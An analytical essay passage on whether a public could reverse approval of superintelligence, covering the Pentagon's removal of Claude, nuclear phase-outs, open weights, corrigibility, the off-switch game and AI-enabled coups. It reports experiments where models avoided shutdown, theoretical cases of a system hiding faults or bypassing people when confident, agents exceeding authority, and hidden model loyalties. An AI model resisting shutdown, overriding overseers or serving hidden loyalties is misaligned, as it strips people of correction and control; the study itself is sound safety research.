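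The Pentagon's own rules caused part of the delay, because any replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office on one takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took a little over seven months, which suggests that people inside a system may overestimate how long leaving it will take, or that officials will relax rules when a minister wants them to.

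The courts probably accounted for little of the delay. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August, the day the six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the first designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings could stand. The law in the California case applies only if the supplier has a bad motive, which Judge Lin did not find. The appeals court read the other law as requiring only a reasonable judgement that the product is a risk, and it accepted evidence that Claude had refused some requests from government researchers.

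The second designation remained in force throughout, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude whatever happened in California. It probably did not need a designation to stop using the product itself. The lawsuits mattered more because they gave contractors hope of using Anthropic's products again. Contractors told Reuters that they were considering whether to unwind the products in a way that would allow a quick return. They still have some reason to consider this, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request in October (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*), and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

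A public withdrawing superintelligence should expect the same behaviour. As long as people think a court or the next election might restore the system, the easiest course for each of them is to wait. If enough of them wait, the withdrawal stalls without anyone openly refusing to carry it out.

### A change of supplier

The Pentagon replaced one AI system with very similar ones, which is much easier than doing without AI. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Harris and Cho note that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including Google and xAI, on those networks. Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude.

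Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. This is sensible for a buyer because it makes any one supplier easier to drop, but it doesn't make AI as a whole easier to give up. It may even make that harder, if more of the department's work comes to depend on some model always being available. The Pentagon's reliance on AI seems to have grown while it was removing Claude. One official told Vincent that he would not see staff who brought him work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

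Another official said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems, where the available AI could not build agents or work inside his inbox. His estimate may not hold for other people's work. But if a whole workforce lost anything near a twelvefold speedup, the government would need far more staff or would have to do far less. If the withdrawal came after some years of use, many of the staff would never have worked without the faster tools.

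### Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power

Some publics have given up an entire technology they had once approved. In June 2000 the German government agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power, which then supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on an average life of about 32 years. Because the companies could recover most of their investments under the cap, the state paid them no compensation at first.

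Germany's government agreed in 2000 to close the country's nuclear reactors, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of twelve years. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, she ordered the oldest reactors off the grid. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies during its war on Ukraine, the government let the last three run through the winter. They closed on 15 April 2023, almost 23 years after the original agreement.

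The 2010 extension made withdrawal more expensive. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that parliament could end nuclear power but owed the companies compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the extension, and for some of the electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to produce but that they no longer could. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The largest share went to Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, which in return dropped its claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. A government that withdraws an approval, restores it and withdraws it again may therefore have to compensate companies that relied on the restored approval.

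Replacing the electricity also harmed people's health. Wind, solar and other renewable sources grew from about 6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2000 to nearly half in 2022, but they did not fill the gap at once. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated how power stations would have run without the closures of 2011. They found that coal-fired power and imports replaced most of the lost output, and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the cost to society. Despite these deaths, Germany could bear the loss in the sense of the third condition.

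Germany still has roughly 1,900 casks of highly radioactive waste in temporary stores and no permanent site for them. The law aimed to choose a site by 2031, but the federal company in charge said in 2022 that the search could last until 2046 or even 2068. In 2017 the electricity companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund to transfer responsibility for storage to the state. Most of that expense comes from having used nuclear power at all. Germany would have faced it even if the reactors had kept running, so it belongs with the effects that withdrawal cannot reverse.

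A slow withdrawal can lose its majority support before it is complete. Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power took 23 years, and by the end public opinion had shifted again. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent of Germans called the closure of the last reactors wrong and 34 per cent called it right.

### Italy's two referendums

Italy left nuclear power much faster. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, large majorities voted for three proposals that removed legal and financial support for nuclear plants. None of the proposals required closing a reactor, but the government took the result as a rejection of the technology, and by 1990 it had permanently shut all the country's reactors. Customers covered the losses of Enel, the state electricity company, through their bills.

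The difference in speed fits the idea of entrenchment. Nuclear power had never supplied as much as 5 per cent of Italy's electricity, so there was little to replace. Two countries can't prove the point, and Chernobyl gave Italian politicians an unusually strong reason to hurry. Italy could also import electricity, and it went on to buy a great deal, much of it from France, where most power comes from reactors. Italians therefore still benefited from nuclear power after ending its use at home. A country that gave up superintelligence and then bought services from foreign systems would be in a similar position, except that a border offers less protection from a superintelligent system than from most accidents at a distant reactor.

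In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring nuclear power back to Italy. A second referendum stopped the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, with about 94 per cent voting against on a turnout of 55 per cent. In October 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government sent parliament a bill that would authorise the government to write rules for new reactors. Italy would have to rebuild most of the industry, because the engineers who ran the old plants retired long ago.

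### Substitutes and time

These cases show that an entrenched technology can be given up. Germany closed reactors that had supplied nearly a third of its electricity, and the Pentagon removed, at least from its military operations, a system that its analysts were using in a war. Both withdrawals required substitutes and took longer than the governments had planned. Germany also had two decades to build wind farms, so its cost of withdrawal fell in some respects while the reactors were still running, whereas the cost in the worked example doubled.

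Whether a public could do the same with superintelligence depends largely on what it would fall back on. If it kept weaker AI, the change might resemble the Pentagon's for tasks that weaker systems or people could still do, with a loss of quality and a year or two of disruption. But tasks that only superintelligence had ever done would have no earlier method to return to. If it ran a power grid too complex for human engineers to understand, for example, the country would have to rebuild the grid before it could switch the system off.

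The other difficulty is that people need time to retrain and build alternatives before the loss becomes bearable. Germans who feared a reactor accident had to accept the risk during the 23-year phase-out, but it fell as each plant closed. If the last superintelligent system left running could do as much damage as all of them together, closing them one by one would not reduce the danger in the same way. A public that had come to fear superintelligence itself would then want them all off at once, and losing them without time to prepare would do the most harm.

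## What survives a shutdown: copies, methods and know-how

If a public managed to switch off every superintelligent system, it would still have to keep anyone from starting one again. Copies of the weights, published methods and the skill of the people who built the systems would outlast the shutdown. A government could recall some copies but almost none of the published methods. It couldn't recall skill, though skill fades when people stop using it.

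### What a government could recall

A model's weights are stored as a computer file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government can order a company to destroy the file and send inspectors to check, provided the company kept it on its own servers and knows where every backup is. A stolen copy would survive the order, and the company might not know about the theft.

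Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes in *Open-weight models* how anyone can download and run some very capable models. Nobody has a full list of the people who hold copies. A downloaded model runs without a connection to its developer, so the developer can't switch it off. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta got some of the links taken down, but the copies stayed in circulation.

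Permission to use a released model may also be irrevocable. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights. A legislature could override the licence and make possessing the model a crime, but police would then have to search for an ordinary file, possibly encrypted, on computers all over the world.

A copy on a disk does nothing until someone runs it. If a superintelligent system needed a large data centre to run, a government that controlled the data centres could still keep the copies idle.

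Published methods are as hard to recall as published weights. In 1979 the U.S. Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the attempt ultimately failed, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. The leading AI companies now publish much less about how they train their best models. A court could order them to destroy their internal code and records, but their engineers would remember much of it.

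Researchers keep their skills after a shutdown, but a government can forbid them to use those skills. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced AI research. A government could keep track of that many people, at least for now.

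### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026.

Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the testing, because people often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where the models may perform below their best.

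Even an eight-month gap is short compared with the five years the public takes to change its mind in the example. If the pattern continued after an approval, people could already have downloaded systems as capable as all but the newest by the time the public voted to withdraw it. But the pattern depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. A company that had built superintelligence might prefer to keep the weights private, and the law that permitted superintelligence could forbid publishing them.

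Governments already have this problem with cyber capabilities. In June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A similar letter to Z.ai would not disable the copies that other people had downloaded.

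### The falling cost of building it again

If a government did destroy every copy, anyone who wanted the system back would have to train it again, which takes less computing as methods and data improve. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If the computing needed for the same result falls by a factor of g each year, matching Grok 4 after t years would take 5 × 10^26 / g^t operations.

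The table applies this formula over five years. Its last column shows how long the training would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and the model fit on the chips. Together, the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
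| None | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years |
| Twofold | 1.6 × 10^25 | about 80 years |
| Threefold | 2 × 10^24 | 10 years |
| Sixfold | 6 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| Tenfold | 5 × 10^21 | 9 days |

The threefold rate draws on three figures collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses about fourfold. The sixfold rate reflects newer and higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on a single scale of capability, finds faster improvement than earlier work, though its result is broadly consistent with that work. Eli's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is 6.3.

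Both rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and finds that their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The rates are hard to measure because researchers often don't know how much computing a company used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. After five years at fiftyfold, one H100 could repeat Grok 4's training in about an hour. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the highest rates could not last that long.

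A group rebuilding a system others have already built would probably progress faster than the leading developers do, because it could learn from their results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that this kind of progress might be 60× per year. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60× was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, but also thought 3× was too low.

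Such comparisons can easily overstate how fast training methods improve, as the case of Grok 4 shows. In January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4 appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scores 148.2 on Epoch's index against Grok 4's 147.4. Epoch estimates that training Kimi took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one eighty-sixth of its figure for Grok 4, which it labels "speculative". But Alibaba had released an open model just 16 days after Grok 4 that scored 145.8 and had used even less computing than Kimi. Most of the saving was therefore available almost from the start, and xAI seems to have used far more computing than it needed to.

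The rates might fall after a withdrawal, because they come from years in which many researchers were competing and companies were training ever larger models. Epoch AI's essay suggests that much of the measured improvement comes from better data and from a few inventions that save more in larger training runs. If nobody could do large runs any more, those savings would be harder to find. A surviving copy would have the opposite effect, because developers can use an old model's answers to train a new one with little computing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the computing.

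Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. If the first system needed 10^29 operations and efficiency improved threefold each year, rebuilding it five years later would still take about 4 × 10^26, which only a few companies could afford. If it came from a method that needed far less computing, many more people could rebuild it as soon as the method was known.

### The case for uninvention

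MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could in an important sense be uninvented, although people commonly say they can't be. Designing them depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People mostly learn it by working alongside someone who already has it. They concluded that if bomb design stopped for about two generations, the diagrams would survive, but nobody would know how to build a working bomb from them.

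The history of the first atomic bomb supports this. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the world's fastest computers, but they said their programs could not replace judgement. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

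Countries that tried to copy a nuclear bomb also struggled. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent theirs. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and needed several years to master it.

Know-how can decline even when a government wants to keep it. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In 2005 the head of its nuclear weapons agency told Slate that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus" (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*).

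MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their evidence. Some designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them reason to stress judgement. The Soviet Union's four years included building an industry to produce plutonium, so they do not measure the difficulty of design alone. A later team would also know that a bomb was possible, could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry, and might settle for something crude. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. They produced a credible design, though they never had to build it.

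### Whether AI could be uninvented

Some of the argument carries over to AI. Training a very large model takes judgement about which data to use, which small experiments to trust and what to do when thousands of chips stop working together. Companies don't write all of this down. If the work stopped for forty years, a new team working from the old papers would probably waste a lot of time and money before getting a comparable result.

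But engineers have already written much of the know-how as code, and code is easy to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves use a computer program as an example of something much easier to copy than to create. Copies of a model's weights are identical, unlike bombs built from the same drawings, which may differ in ways that matter. Someone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how to train one.

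AI researchers can also practice more easily than bomb designers could. They can train a small model in an afternoon on a computer bought in a shop, whereas bomb designers could test ideas only in rare, expensive explosions, and not at all after a test ban. Lessons from small models don't always hold for large ones, but they would help a new team recover lost skills faster than a bomb designer could.

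The models hold some of the know-how. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Today's models avoid part of that barrier because they learn from examples rather than from written rules. If a surviving model could do AI research, it would keep that skill even after many engineers had retired.

Finally, a public might keep weaker AI so that it could cope without superintelligence. Thousands of engineers would then go on practising closely related skills, just as the nuclear power industry maintains skills that are useful for building bombs. This kind of withdrawal would be the easiest to live with, but it would preserve most of the knowledge needed to rebuild superintelligence.

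Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons are for. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people can abandon a technology without forgetting it, and that they drop things that are no longer useful. Superintelligence would be hard to abandon in this way, because some company or government would probably still see an advantage in having it even after a majority of the public had changed its mind.

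Lost skill would still slow such a group down and give others more time to find it. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi pointed out that American intelligence had monitored even South Africa's small, secret bomb programme in reasonable detail. They did not think loss of skill was enough by itself, and also wanted strict control of bomb-making materials.

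### What a lasting withdrawal would have to control

The nearest equivalent of those materials in AI is the specialised chip. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. But he warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

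Scher and colleagues have published a detailed design for an international prohibition that relies on these chokepoints. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access to data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Members would impose export controls and sanctions on countries that stayed out, and could take stronger measures if someone tried to build superintelligence.

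The thresholds would not hold for long if training kept getting more efficient. If efficiency improved threefold a year, repeating Grok 4's training would still exceed the ban's limit after five years. At sixfold a year it would need only approval, and at tenfold it would need no permission. The coalition could lower the thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. The design therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, though its designers say they dislike this and see no alternative. To enforce the restriction, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which is much harder than counting chips.

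These measures are meant for a time before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Inspectors would mainly need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one, because the agreement allows people to keep using existing models. After superintelligence had been deployed, the model that had to stay off would already exist, so inspectors would have to find out which model each data centre was running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive.

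The exemption for small groups of chips is riskier after deployment than before. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so before deployment they pose little danger. But they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. If a superintelligent system were no larger than that, someone with a stolen copy could run it on equipment that the agreement leaves unmonitored. The copy would run slowly and serve few people, but it might help its owner find more efficient methods and build a successor. To prevent this, the coalition would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

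A shutdown after five years of deployment would require finding many more chips than an earlier one, because the world would probably have many more data centres by then. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. More people would also have the relevant skills.

After a bad experience with superintelligence, a public might be readier to accept such controls. The political will for them does not exist today, according to the paper that proposes them, and regret could supply some of it. But other countries might not share the regret. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so one country's withdrawal would do little to keep superintelligence from returning elsewhere.

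A coalition could go further and dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others time to intervene. But dismantling the chips would also take away the weaker AI that hospitals and ministries were falling back on.

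## Whether those who gained power could be made to give it back

Destroying weights and dismantling chips require someone who can make the systems' owners comply. After five years of superintelligence, the public and its government might no longer have that power. It could have passed to the system itself or to the company or state that commands it, or voters could have lost their leverage because the economy no longer needs their work and taxes.

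### Systems that accept correction

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

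A system may resist being shut down even if it has no instinct for survival. If its goal is to keep hospital waiting lists short, and the lists would grow without it, preventing its own shutdown serves that goal.

The obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 by the system's own measure. If shutting down on command is worth 60, the system gains by keeping people away from the button, perhaps by hiding a fault. If shutting down is worth 140, the system gains by getting people to press the button, and might deliberately cause harm to alarm them. At exactly 100, both incentives disappear, but the system then has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues examined several such schemes and found none that met all their requirements.

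*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method meant to make a system with any goal accept shutdown, and an extension covers new agents that the system creates. Nobody has been able to test such a method on a superintelligent system.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that aims at whatever is good for people but is unsure what that is. Given a possible action, the system can take it without consulting people, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the system off.

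Suppose an AI system that aims to benefit people is considering an action that is worth +10 to them with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the system first lets a person decide whether to switch it off, and that person always knows whether the action is good, only good actions go ahead. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the system leaves its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person always chooses correctly, such a system never gains by disabling the switch, whatever it believes about the action.

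But people sometimes stop good actions and approve bad ones. If they make each mistake at rate e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once. Above that rate, the system does better by ignoring them.

The threshold falls as the system becomes more confident. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only when e is below 1 − p, so the system defers only when people are less likely to be wrong than it is.

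| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if people never err | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A superintelligent system would by definition be better than voters at predicting what its actions will do, which is bad news for a public that wants to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the toddler a big red off switch. A superintelligent system might have similar grounds for not deferring to an electorate.

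They also derived a general formula. If the system's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how much more readily people approve an action as it gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that they overrule the system's best guess. The first term shrinks as the system grows more certain. A designer could keep a system less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, so a company competing for customers would have a reason not to. Yet according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a system dealing with fallible people will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

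### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that the system already aims at people's good, and *Corrigibility Transformation* describes giving a system that aim as a difficult open problem. The game also assumes that asking people has no downside and that the system faces the choice only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the system could learn about people's wishes in some other way, it might disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

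The person in the original game also knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, someone wants to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her AI assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average result is worth 1. Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs old code without asking, and the average result is worth 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing her, even though they have the same goal and she makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues also found that in some cases, giving people more information makes the assistant defer less.

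A more important gap for withdrawal is that the system in the game treats a person's decision as evidence about what is good for her. If voters removed a system that was making them healthier and richer because they would rather govern themselves, their decision would count as an error in the game unless the payoffs included the value of self-government. A public that withdraws its approval is giving an order, and it wants the system to obey even if the system has good reason to think the order unwise.

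### How existing models respond to shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such arguments show AI would be hard to shut down when it mattered most. A system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat most of them. Staying switched on might serve one of these goals without serving them as a whole.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind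 later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the result.

He argues against the claim that a system would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. A public might withdraw its approval for much less, and the threat of catastrophe would then give the system no reason to comply. The maths experiment is closer to that situation, since the models' only reason to stay on was an ordinary task. In 2026 AI companies also disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded the authority people had given them.

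According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), regulators can't rely on a stop mechanism inside the system, so they need gates and permissions outside it that work without its cooperation. Such gates would help the public only if the people operating them wanted the system stopped.

### The commanders' promise

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility as obedience to programmers. A perfectly corrigible system would do what the people controlling it told it to do, so it would help them ignore a vote if they wanted to.

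Those who gained power might have promised, before the public gave its approval, to switch the system off on request. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains why such promises are weak. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make enforceable contracts at no cost will bargain to an efficient outcome, whoever owns what at the start. The state normally enforces contracts, but no higher authority can enforce them against whoever controls the state, so only someone stronger could enforce a promise to return power.

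Suppose keeping control of a superintelligence is worth 40 to its commanders and costs the public 100. If the public paid them 60 to give it up, both sides would gain. But if the commanders hand over control first, the public no longer needs to pay, and if the public pays first, the commanders can keep both the money and control. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine gave up less than it might seem, because Moscow had kept operational control of the weapons, but commanders deciding whether to give up superintelligence would probably still remember the case.

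*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even if using them meant redistributing power. With superintelligence, it is hard to find something that would still bind the people who command it.

Acemoglu accepts that rulers sometimes keep unenforceable promises because citizens could punish them later. Suppose cooperation brings a ruler 10 a year, and he values each year's gain at 90 per cent of the year before. Together these gains are worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 to him, so he keeps his word as long as breaking it would bring him less than 100. Superintelligence could increase what he gains by breaking his word and reduce what citizens can take from him afterwards.

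For now, governments are usually stronger than AI companies. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of a government order that it disputed. The commitment problem becomes acute if a company becomes more powerful than the state, or if the state itself commands the AI.

### AI-enabled coups

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

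They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army and ministries later adopt without knowing. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, develop weapons and break into other people's computers.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so their argument rests on what future systems might be able to do. But commanders who wanted to defeat a withdrawal would not need to stage a coup, because they would already have the system. They could refuse to hand it over and wait for the opposition to tire. The police and soldiers sent to enforce the vote would have to overcome whatever defences the system could organise.

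An aligned system, one that reliably pursues the aims its designers intended, might obey the public even if its commanders told it to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups. If that training worked, a lawful withdrawal of approval might succeed even if the people in charge opposed it.

The system would then need to recognise a lawful withdrawal. If a legislature ordered a shutdown and the president declared the order invalid, the system would in effect decide a constitutional dispute that affected its own future. Training it to refuse some of its operators' orders would also make it less corrigible, so a mistake in that training would be harder to correct. Requiring it always to accept shutdown would avoid part of this difficulty, but anyone with access to the switch could then turn it off.

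### An economy that no longer needs voters

Voters could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. Elections might continue while governments had less and less to fear from ignoring the results.

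Roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. If companies replaced most workers with AI, the government would collect most of its money from the owners of AI systems instead. A majority that wanted to remove those systems would be asking the government to give up its main source of revenue. A general strike would also achieve little, because machines would be doing most of the work.

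Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, describe a similar loss of leverage. They stress that cost and scale drive it no matter how well models follow their designers' intentions. They also think it could begin well before AI has automated all human work.

States funded by oil provide a partial comparison, since they too can raise money without taxing most of their citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Other researchers have disputed that oil is the cause, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners also have considerable political influence without working, though they live among relatives and neighbours who do. So people can keep political power after their labour is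 no longer needed, particularly if their institutions were strong beforehand. It is less clear that they could keep it if hardly anyone's labour were needed.

Such a loss would be hard to reverse because there might be no single holder to confront. A company can obey an order to hand over its weights, but nobody could make voters economically necessary again on command. The country would have to rebuild jobs and tax revenue around people, and its government would have to want this after the pressure to listen to them had gone.

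### Checks that fail together

Democracies already give power to experts whose work most voters can't follow in detail. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether the methods used to control those experts would also work on a superintelligent system. He imagines a single system with a limited public role, such as monitoring a treaty. In this scenario, the system at least tries to do its job, and human institutions have the formal power to suspend or dissolve it.

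At present, the methods can make up for weaknesses in one another. If a central bank explains its reasoning poorly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and the government can still appoint a new one.

Rost argues that this independence would disappear. Legislators can question a governor because economists on their staff help them judge the answers. If nobody could independently assess a superintelligent system's conduct, published explanations and hearings would achieve little, and officials wouldn't know when to impose a sanction. He thinks the system's legitimacy, its accountability and the public's ability to contest its decisions would all fail for the same reason.

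In a hypothetical example, three independent checks each fail 10 per cent of the time, so all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If the checks instead always fail from the same cause, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often.

Rost's example of corrigibility is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed with full authority for up to six months. His job was to preserve the constitution, not change it. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, his place in a community that expected him to step down, and the consequences he would face if he didn't. A superintelligent system might be free of all three constraints.

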